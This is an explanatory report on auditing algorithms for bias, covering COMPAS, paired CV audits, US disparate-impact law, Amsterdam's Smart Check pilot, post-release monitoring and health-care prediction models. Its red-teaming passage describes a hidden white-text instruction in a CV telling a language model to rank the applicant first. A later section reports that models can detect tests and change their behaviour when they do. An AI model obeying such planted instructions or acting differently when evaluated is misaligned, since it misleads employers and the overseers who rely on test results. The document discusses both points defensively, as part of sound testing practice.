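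The three conditions can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If qualified people score y on average and unqualified people score x, then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = p(1 − y + x). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only when 1 − y + x is zero. This makes x = 0 and y = 1, so every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0.

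Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to scores from people as well as software, so replacing the CV tool with a recruiter would not remove the conflict.

Auditors should check the base rates, which the proofs take as given. If the 20 per cent figure for group B came from managers who underrated its members, more than 200 members of the group are actually qualified. Correcting the records might then reduce the conflict. To justify a gap by citing different base rates, a developer must show that its measure of ability is sound.

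### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records in the two years after they were scored (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 or more as higher risk.

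| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low-risk, among those who did reoffend | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher-risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

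ProPublica concluded that the program was biased because Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher-risk. The program's developer, Northpointe (later equivant), rejected that conclusion "unequivocally" in its *Response to ProPublica*. Northpointe argued that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. ProPublica agreed that the ratings were equally predictive, but replied that the wrong predictions still fell unequally on Black and white defendants.

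Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova showed that their findings are compatible, because a score with equal predictive value must have unequal error rates when 51 per cent of one group and 39 per cent of the other reoffend. The error rates remained unequal at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had called too low. Northpointe could have equalised them only by giving up equal predictive value or making perfect predictions.

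Which measure Northpointe should have chosen is still open to debate. One argument for its choice is that a judge needs a given score to mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that otherwise the judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to race.

The case for ProPublica's measure depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence. Among defendants who do not reoffend, Black defendants would then serve more extra time on average than white defendants. The difference equals the added sentence multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an added sentence of 12 months, that is 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months. This is a strong reason to care about error rates when a high score leads to punishment,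 but a weaker one when it only leads to an offer of drug treatment or job training.

The data also have weaknesses. ProPublica counted new arrests and charges rather than crimes, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the difference in base rates is partly a difference in policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica selected cases had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the error lowers the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

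A high-risk rating also predicted reoffending less accurately for women than for men. Among defendants rated high-risk, 61.2 per cent of men but only 47.5 per cent of women reoffended. Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated that equal predictive values would require a cut-off of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. The false positive rates would then be 39 per cent for men and 9 per cent for women.

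An American employer could not use that solution, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from setting different cut-off scores on employment tests for different sexes or races. The developer of the CV tool would have to change what the tool measures, for example by no longer scoring gaps in employment.

### Changing only a name or a label

With paired tests, an auditor can measure bias without judging who is qualified. The auditor submits the same CV twice, changing only the name, as economists did when they sent fictitious applications to employers. The method suits language models because they can read thousands of CVs cheaply. Their answers can vary from one run to the next, so the auditor should submit each version several times.

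Pairing also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 CVs under a man's name and again under a woman's. The tool selects 60 of them only under the man's name and 30 only under the woman's, and treats the other 910 alike. The gap in selection rates is 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 5. If the auditor had instead used CVs from 1,000 separate men and 1,000 separate women, with selection rates near one half, the interval would extend more than 4 points either way, and the auditor could not rule out chance as the cause of the same gap.

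Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima Alunty*, used group labels to test how language models judge marriage prospects in India. They took real profiles from the matchmaking site Shaadi.com and varied the candidate's caste across five categories and income across five brackets. They then asked models from five families, including GPT, Gemini and Llama, to rate each match from the standpoint of a bride or groom of a stated caste, using a 10-point scale for social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility.

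Matches within a caste received average ratings up to about 30 per cent higher than matches between castes. Ratings fell further as the distance between the two castes grew, and Dalits, the group at the bottom of the hierarchy, received an additional penalty. Because the rest of the profile stayed the same, the differences must come from the labels.

Low ratings for the social acceptance of inter-caste marriages do not clearly show that a model is itself biased. Naik and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which only about 5 per cent of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, so a model that accurately predicted other people's prejudice would also give low ratings. The distinction matters less to a person on a matchmaking site that ranks candidates by those ratings, since a low rating hurts them either way.

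Names can suggest age, class and religion as well as race and gender, which makes audits that change a name harder to interpret. If a CV scores lower with the name Lakisha than with Emily, the gap may reflect assumptions about class as well as race. Using many names for each group helps. A plain label such as "woman" isolates the characteristic, but it makes the CV look unusual, which may reveal that it is a test.

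Paired tests also miss indirect bias. If the tool marks down career breaks, it will give a CV with a break the same low score under a man's or a woman's name, so the test will not detect any bias. The tool may still select far fewer women, because more women have taken breaks. Comparing selection rates can also miss bias, because a tool that penalises women's names may still select men and women at equal rates if it favours qualifications that more women have. An auditor who uses only one of these methods can therefore miss bias that the other would detect.

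### Why a statistical gap does not settle the legal question

American law recognises two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. On the traditional reading, an employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate.

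A gap in selection rates is only the first step of a disparate-impact claim. Traditionally, the applicant must show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the applicant must then show that a less discriminatory alternative exists (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News Service). European law on indirect discrimination also lets employers justify a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage.

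A gap alone therefore does not amount to unlawful discrimination. If the supermarket's pharmacies hire only licensed pharmacists and fewer men than women hold a licence, the impact ratio for men may be low, but the requirement is lawful because the job needs it. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An impact ratio does not measure this, so the employer needs evidence that applicants with higher scores do the job better.

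Ferrara proposes testing whether a tool's ranking still depends on sex or race after the auditor controls for job-relevant features. This can distinguish the effect of a licence requirement from unexplained bias, but only if the auditor chooses the features well. An auditor who counts an unbroken work history as relevant will wrongly excuse the harm that the supermarket's tool does to women who have taken career breaks.

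A tool can also discriminate without producing a gap in selection rates between groups. Rejecting a woman because of her sex is unlawful even if the tool selects women at a higher rate than men. Ferrara describes how a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that a balanced final result is not a defence for an employer whose test disproportionately excludes Black candidates.

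The four-fifths rule does not mark the legal boundary. Under the guidelines that contain it, a smaller disparity can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The federal government is now abandoning those guidelines. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they are unconstitutional. In its view, the disparate-impact provisions cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations on 31 July. The EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

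Employers who stop measuring bias would still be taking a risk. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ opinion neither amends the statute nor ends disparate-impact claims by private individuals or under state law. The Supreme Court may change that, as it is due to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says the ruling could also affect employment cases.

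## Checking a system before release

The developer should finish checking the CV tool for bias and other harms before anyone's job application depends on it. The developer should decide which harms to check for, how to measure them and what limits to set before seeing any results.

| Step | What the developer does | Document it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| State the use | Limits the tool to ranking applicants for shop and warehouse jobs, and names the people it may affect | Statement of purpose |
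| List and rank harms | Forecasts who could suffer, how badly and how often | Impact assessment |
| Choose measures and limits | Sets, for example, a minimum impact ratio and a maximum share of qualified people rejected | Test plan, dated before testing |
| Test | Runs the tool on suitable CVs | Test report and description of the data |
| Try to make it fail | Pays testers to look for CVs that the tool mishandles | Log of failures and how to reproduce them |
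| Fix and retest | Changes the tool and repeats every test | Record of changes and second test report |
| Decide | Releases, restricts, delays or abandons the tool | Signed decision that states the residual risk |

### Forecasting who may be harmed

An impact assessment begins with the system's stated use, because the harm a system can do depends on how people use it. "Ranking applicants for warehouse jobs" is specific enough to test, but "improving recruitment" is too vague.

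*Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, by Hasan, Brown and colleagues, describes a method based on four years of assessing systems for clients. Assessors read research and press reports on similar tools, talk to customers, designers and support staff, and write down every harm they can find. They rank the harms only afterwards, so an unwelcome one is less likely to be dropped before anyone has considered it.

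To rank the harms, assessors trace each one to the feature that causes it and ask whether the tool needs that feature. If a CV-screening tool penalises career breaks because it scores continuous employment, the developer may be able to remove that score with little loss. The assessors then multiply each harm's severity by its likelihood. They do the same for the closest alternative without AI, in this case recruiters reading the CVs themselves.

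Suppose the assessors rate the severity of an unfair rejection as 10. They expect the tool to reject 3 per cent of applicants unfairly because of career breaks, and 0.01 per cent because of mixed-up records. Multiplying severity by probability gives expected harms of 0.3 and 0.001. If recruiters would unfairly reject 5 per cent over career breaks but never confuse two people, the tool reduces the larger harm and introduces the smaller one. Adding the harms together would hide both the new harm and who bears the harm. Hasan and colleagues argue that even if driverless cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, the risk is still significant if it falls more heavily on people of colour.

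These figures are forecasts, and a developer eager to launch may set them too low. Organisations can also treat the assessment as paperwork. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. Some described privacy assessments that took years, and frameworks that turned into checklists because many questions did not suit the case. Some organisations chose not to test for discrimination because they feared for their reputation. Many interviewees thought the essential part was discussing whether the algorithm was justified, which filling in a form does not require.

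### Setting limits and finding test data

*What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias* (Hall, 2022) recommends starting with simple measures that have accepted thresholds, because people lose interest in complicated ones that nobody can explain. This is sensible if the threshold applies in the setting where the system will be used. Weerts points out that the four-fifths rule, which computer scientists often cite as a general limit, has no standing in Dutch law.

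How developers present a result can also influence the decision. One of Weerts' interviewees noted that the difference between selection rates of 0.25 and 0.30 can be described as 5 percentage points or 20 per cent. Several data professionals objected to having to decide for themselves what gap was acceptable. The test plan should therefore name the person who approved each limit, give the reasons, and fix in advance how the report will present the results. Hasan and colleagues likewise refuse to change the scope of their bias tests once they and the client have agreed on it.

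Hasan and colleagues require test data to resemble the conditions of real use, include people's own descriptions of their race and sex, and contain enough cases from each relevant group. For the CV tool, the best data would be real CVs from people likely to apply for the jobs. Small developers often cannot get these, so Hasan and colleagues suggest that such developers write artificial CVs to test for particular suspected faults.

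Detecting rare faults takes very large samples. If a tool handles n representative, independent cases without an error, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, 3,000 CVs processed without an error rule out error rates above about 0.1 per cent. To show that the tool mixes up records less than once in 10,000 applications, the developer would need about 30,000 CVs without a mix-up. Few developers can check that many results by hand, so they also have to search for rare faults deliberately.

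### Trying to make the system fail

In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, testers choose the cases most likely to cause trouble. For the CV tool, they might submit applications from two people with the same name and postcode, a CV in two columns, or a foreign qualification. They might also submit a CV containing an instruction to rank the applicant first, written in white text that a language model can read but a recruiter cannot see.

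The testers should not be the people who built the tool, and they should include people who know the work and people the tool may disadvantage. Hall describes a form of discrimination called "screenout", in which disabled applicants cannot get through the system. An applicant who cannot see the screen, or whose speech the software cannot recognize, may never submit an application. The selection rates could then look balanced because they leave out these applicants.

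Adversarial tests do not measure how often a fault occurs in ordinary use. If testers break the tool in 40 of 200 attempts, it will not necessarily fail one real applicant in five, because the testers were looking for failures. If they find nothing, the developer learns only that these testers could not break the tool in the time they had. The testers should therefore log the time they spent and the methods they tried, including those that exposed no faults.

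After a repair, the developer should repeat all the tests and add new cases. The second report should also show each group's results as well as the gap between them. If the tool wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified men and 20 per cent of qualified women, raising the men's rate to 20 per cent would close the gap without helping any women. Weerts warns that automatic methods for removing bias can do this. None of her interviewees used such methods, and those who discussed them preferred to find the cause of the bias.

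The final decision should cover a particular version of the tool, the job types and the range of cut-offs that the developer tested. Someone with the authority to cancel the launch should sign it.

### Why a pass may not hold in real use

A deployer can invalidate a check of a CV-screening tool by changing a setting, such as the cut-off, or by using the tool for other jobs or for CVs in another language. The developer can block some of these changes in the software. For the rest, the deployer needs to know which settings and uses the developer tested, and should repeat the check if it goes outside them.

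The test may also measure the wrong thing. Weerts gives the example of an algorithm that predicts whether an applicant will be promoted within two years. If managers have favoured men, a model can predict promotions accurately and still be poor at finding good workers. Removing sex from the data does not solve the problem, because the model can reconstruct the same pattern from other details. A program meant to detect benefit fraud may likewise predict innocent mistakes on forms, and improving its accuracy would not fix that. The developer needs evidence, independent of the accuracy score, that the predicted outcome is the one that matters.

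Even a well-designed test of the software leaves out the staff who use it. Suppose the CV tool recommends 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.9. Recruiters then overturn one in five of the men's rejections but only one in 20 of the women's. The final selection rates are 60 and 47.75 per cent, and the ratio falls just below 0.8. Recruiters who accepted every recommendation would avoid that result but let through all the tool's mistakes. A trial with real recruiters is the only way to find out before release how they are likely to use the tool.

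*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that little research shows what public-sector systems do inside the organisations that use them. Official records may not help much. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries in the Canadian government's AI register and found that it systematically leaves out how much discretion staff have, what training they need and how they handle uncertain results.

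### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm is one of the best-documented tests of this procedure. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found real errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), it also hoped to spare people the debts that come from having to repay benefits.

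The city took many precautions. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Its designers chose a type of model whose scores people can explain. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, lists assessments of the system's effects on privacy and human rights. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff received training and written instructions not to trust the model too much.

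The city also consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story. The city dropped age and several other variables on the advice of the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through an algorithm was "disproportionate".

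#### The bias found before the pilot

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city tested fairness by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, aiming to spread needless investigations evenly.

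Amsterdam's welfare fraud model failed. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical part of the 2025 investigation, found that the model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do, and found that caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

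To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. In a simplified example, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants needed investigation. The developers count each Western applicant who needed investigation 1.25 times and each non-Western one 0.83 times. They swap these weights for the 60 Western and 40 non-Western applicants who did not need investigation. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of about 50, so in the weighted data nationality no longer predicts who needs investigation.

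After the change, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened, but the city had not checked for bias against parents.

#### The pilot and the decision to stop

Starting in spring 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

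Unrepresentative training data probably explain the extra investigations, though the reversed bias is harder to explain. More than half of the training cases needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of benefit recipients. Among Dutch applicants, the original model caught roughly 44 per cent of the applications that needed investigation and wrongly flagged roughly 26 per cent of the rest. At those rates, if 500 of 1,000 applications need investigation, the model flags 220 correctly and 130 wrongly, so 37 per cent of its flags are wrong. If only 70 need investigation, it flags 31 correctly and 242 wrongly, so 89 per cent are wrong. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

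The city's account is more favourable. Its research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is easier to check because Lighthouse Reports published its data and code. However, privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

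The city's caution about bias may be justified, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. The rate for women would be 22 per cent higher, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so chance could explain it. If both rates were twice as high, the interval would lie just above zero.

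The project team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but in November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

#### Whether risk-proofing worked

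The decision to stop was a success. The city had made preventing discrimination a condition of continuing. It ran a limited pilot, looked at the results and gave up a project it had spent years on. Without the pilot, it might have used the model on every applicant.

The tests before the pilot failed, however. They indicated that the model was fairer and more accurate than caseworkers, and the city relied on them when it let the model influence whom investigators pursued. The model then wrongly flagged real applicants during the pilot. The city could have reduced that risk by running the corrected model on new applications for several months while caseworkers still made the decisions, and by investigating a random sample of those the model had not flagged.

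Some critics thought that better tests would not have been enough. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, said that it had used every tool of responsible AI on "fundamentally a bad idea". The Participation Council had asked the city to stop the project 20 months before it did, for reasons that no improvement in the error rate could have addressed. The city used the council's advice to improve the model but went ahead despite the council's objection to the whole project. An impact assessment is of limited use if it can lead only to improvements in a system and not to a decision to abandon it.

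When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased, as Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but repeatedly postponed it. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists better accuracy and more equal treatment among its advantages. Another city that relied on the entry would not learn how the pilot ended.

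### Models that can do almost anything

Unlike Amsterdam, the developer of a general-purpose language model cannot describe exactly what its model is for, because people use it to write software, ask about illnesses and draft contracts, and they keep finding new uses. Even 50 tasks in 20 languages for five kinds of user make 5,000 combinations, and connecting the model to other software adds more. The developer can test only a sample, and usually concentrates on faults that would matter in many settings. A company that builds a CV tool on the model still has to do its own check.

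A model may look safer in a test than it would be in use if it can recognise the test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models can tell tests from real use well above chance, and that newer models generally do so better than older ones from the same company. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can also change their behaviour when they detect a test. A model may also look less safe in a test than it would be in use, if it behaves badly because it treats the situation as a simulation without consequences.

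Developers have begun to check whether models recognise when they are being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. A higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they are unrealistic, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that the ability to recognise tests takes several forms, so a developer who checks for only one may draw the wrong conclusion about a safety score.

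More realistic tests would help, but a model might still recognise them as tests without the developers knowing. Developers therefore also need safeguards that would work even if the model behaved worse in use than in testing. The developer of the CV tool could, for example, give the model access only to the CVs and require a recruiter to approve every rejection.

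## Checking a system in use

Some faults appear only after release, because applicants, software and staff all change. The supermarket needs to keep checking its CV tool for as long as the tool is in use, and the EU AI Act will require the tool's developer to monitor it too. Outsiders can also check the tool. They see less of it, but the company does not decide what they look for.

### What to log and track

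For each application, the log should record the tool's version, the information it used, the score, the cut-off, the recruiter's decision and the final result. It should include applicants whom the tool never showed to a recruiter. Applicants' sex, race and age belong in a separate file that recruiters cannot open but analysts can link to the log.

Barcelona's public employment agency lacked many of these records. Its analysts search a commercial platform, TalentClue, for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. *Applied and Filtered* examined about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The agency had not recorded which candidates a search left out or which keywords its analysts used, and it did not systematically collect data on what happened after shortlisting. The candidate's gender was missing from 24 per cent of the records. TalentClue kept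 its matching and ranking methods secret from the agency and the auditors.

Overall, men and women fared about equally, but for jobs with mid-range salaries the agency shortlisted women at only 0.79 times the rate of men. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although that age group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. Comparing selection rates cannot reveal a group that is missing from the data. The supermarket should therefore track results by hiring stage and job type, and compare its applicants with the local workforce.

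Engineers have long monitored software for crashes and falling accuracy, but less often for fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a 2017 checklist of 28 tests for machine-learning systems. None of the checklist's seven monitoring tests covers fairness.

### When to review and when to withdraw

A monthly check can miss a small but lasting change. Suppose the developer has repaired the CV tool, and the supermarket now expects to select about 40 per cent of both men and women and tolerates a gap of up to 4 percentage points. With about 330 women and 500 men applying each month, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 7 points either side of the observed gap. If the gap settles at 7 points, the interval in a typical month runs from about 0 to 14 points. Amazon sells a monitoring service that raises an alert when a period's interval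 falls outside an allowed range. Because this interval overlaps the tolerated range, the service would usually not raise an alert.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* proposes a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which carries small excesses over from one period to the next:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gₜ − k)

Here gₜ is this month's gap, k is the tolerated gap and Sₜ is the running total. With a gap of 7 points and a tolerance of 4, the total grows by 3 a month and passes an alarm level of 10 in the fourth month, though chance variation could make this happen a little earlier or later. A lower alarm level would catch the change sooner but produce more false alarms.

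Other events should prompt a review even if the selection rates look normal.

| Signal | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs change | The share of CVs the tool cannot read doubles | Recruiters read those CVs, and the developer looks for the cause |
| The software changes | The vendor moves to a new language model | The developer reruns a fixed set of test CVs before the new version scores anyone |
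| Staff behaviour changes | Recruiters stop overruling the tool | A manager checks whether they still read the CVs |
| Someone reports serious harm | An applicant shows that the tool used a stranger's record | The supermarket corrects her case and searches for similar ones |
| Records go missing | A week of logs is lost | The supermarket treats the gap as a fault |

The supermarket should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the tool. Good grounds include ongoing serious harm, a fault the developer cannot fix by a set date, and records too poor to show whether the tool is working. One named person should be able to switch the tool off without asking the department that bought it.

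Withdrawing the tool is realistic only if someone can take over its work. At ten minutes per CV, reviewing 10,000 applications a year would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly the working year of one full-time recruiter. If the supermarket has no one available, it will be tempted to keep a faulty tool running. It should also use the logs to find people the tool wrongly rejected and reconsider them.

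### Why the records can mislead

#### Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done

Suppose the tool selects 400 of 1,000 applicants, and 320 of them prove to be qualified. If 60 of the 600 rejected applicants were also qualified, the tool missed 16 per cent of the qualified people. If 300 were, it missed 48 per cent. The supermarket's records would look the same in both cases.

It could find out by interviewing a random 100 of the people the tool rejected. If 20 are qualified, the tool probably missed about 120 in all, or 27 per cent of the qualified applicants. This estimate is far better than none, though a sample of this size leaves a range of roughly 19 to 34 per cent.

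Sometimes the outcome exists but is slow or expensive to collect. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a workaround for checking tools that read medical images. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and a program compares them with the tool's predictions. The extracted diagnoses can also be wrong. If the tool is right in 95 per cent of yes-or-no cases, the extracted diagnoses are right in 90 per cent and the errors are independent, the two will agree in only 86 per cent. If agreement later drops to 80 per cent, either the tool or the extraction could have got worse, so people still have to check a sample by hand. Ferrara warns that estimating accuracy and fairness is very hard without any outcome data, and that impossibility theorems limit what any method can achieve.

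#### Applicants and software change

A hiring tool can perform worse over time even if no one changes it. Suppose it misses 10 per cent of qualified applicants with unbroken work histories and 40 per cent of those with career breaks. If a tenth of qualified applicants have had a break, the tool misses 13 per cent overall. If a nearby factory closes and the share with a break rises to half, the tool misses 25 per cent.

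In Barcelona, the gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit in one of those years would not have shown the size of the gap in the other. Rerunning a fixed set of test CVs helps to identify the cause of such a change. If their scores change, the software has changed. If only selection rates change, the cause lies with the applicants, the vacancies or the staff.

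#### Decisions shape the next data

Suppose the tool sends 80 men and 20 women to interview, and half of each group later do well in the job. The supermarket now has records of 40 successful men and 10 successful women. If the developer trains the next version to look for people who resemble past successes, that version may favour men, although women were just as likely to do well. Ferrara notes that such feedback loops can perpetuate unfairness even when the model is fair and does not change.

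In medicine, a warning can change the outcome it predicts. If a program warns that a patient is about to become seriously ill, and early treatment prevents the illness, the record will show a false alarm, making the program look worse than it is.

#### Several people and tools decide together

A job website may show the supermarket's advert to fewer women, the CV tool may score women lower, and recruiters may prefer men at interview. If women's chances at each of these three stages are 0.9 times men's, their overall chance is 0.9³, or about 0.73, times men's. The process as a whole then fails the four-fifths test even though each stage passes it.

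A rejected woman could not tell which stage had kept her from getting the job. Full records of each stage would let an auditor calculate the three ratios separately. Barcelona's auditors had five years of data, but they still could not separate the effect of the platform's ranking from that of the analysts' choice of keywords, because they had no records of either.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

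A system can also pass every routine check because its developer is monitoring the wrong outcome. A well-known example is an American program that selected patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied programs of this type to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

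The hospital automatically identified patients for the care scheme if their risk scores were in the top 3 per cent. It asked doctors to consider others in the top 45 per cent. The researchers had the program's inputs, scores and training target, which they linked to patients' later diagnoses, laboratory tests and costs.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score. The developer had trained the program to predict the next year's medical costs, without using race as an input. At the same level of illness, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this spending gap partly to practical barriers to seeing a doctor and partly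 to how the health system treats Black patients.

A monitor that compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

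They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in that group | Black patients in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

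All three did reasonably well at finding expensive and ill patients, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first and the last. Doctors' judgment corrected little of the original bias. Of the patients who joined the scheme, 19.2 per cent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health from the same group.

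The study covered one hospital, but the program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the program to predict a mix of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to include an improved version in a later release. This test used existing data, so it shows that the bias could be reduced, but not that more Black patients received care.

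### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals may also use a program for years before anyone outside the company that makes it measures how well it works. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

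Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent, yet missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. About one in eight of the stays with an alert, 843 in all, involved sepsis. The model caught only 183 sepsis patients to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. Its AUC, the chance that it scored a random stay with sepsis higher than a random stay without it, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported a substantially better figure.

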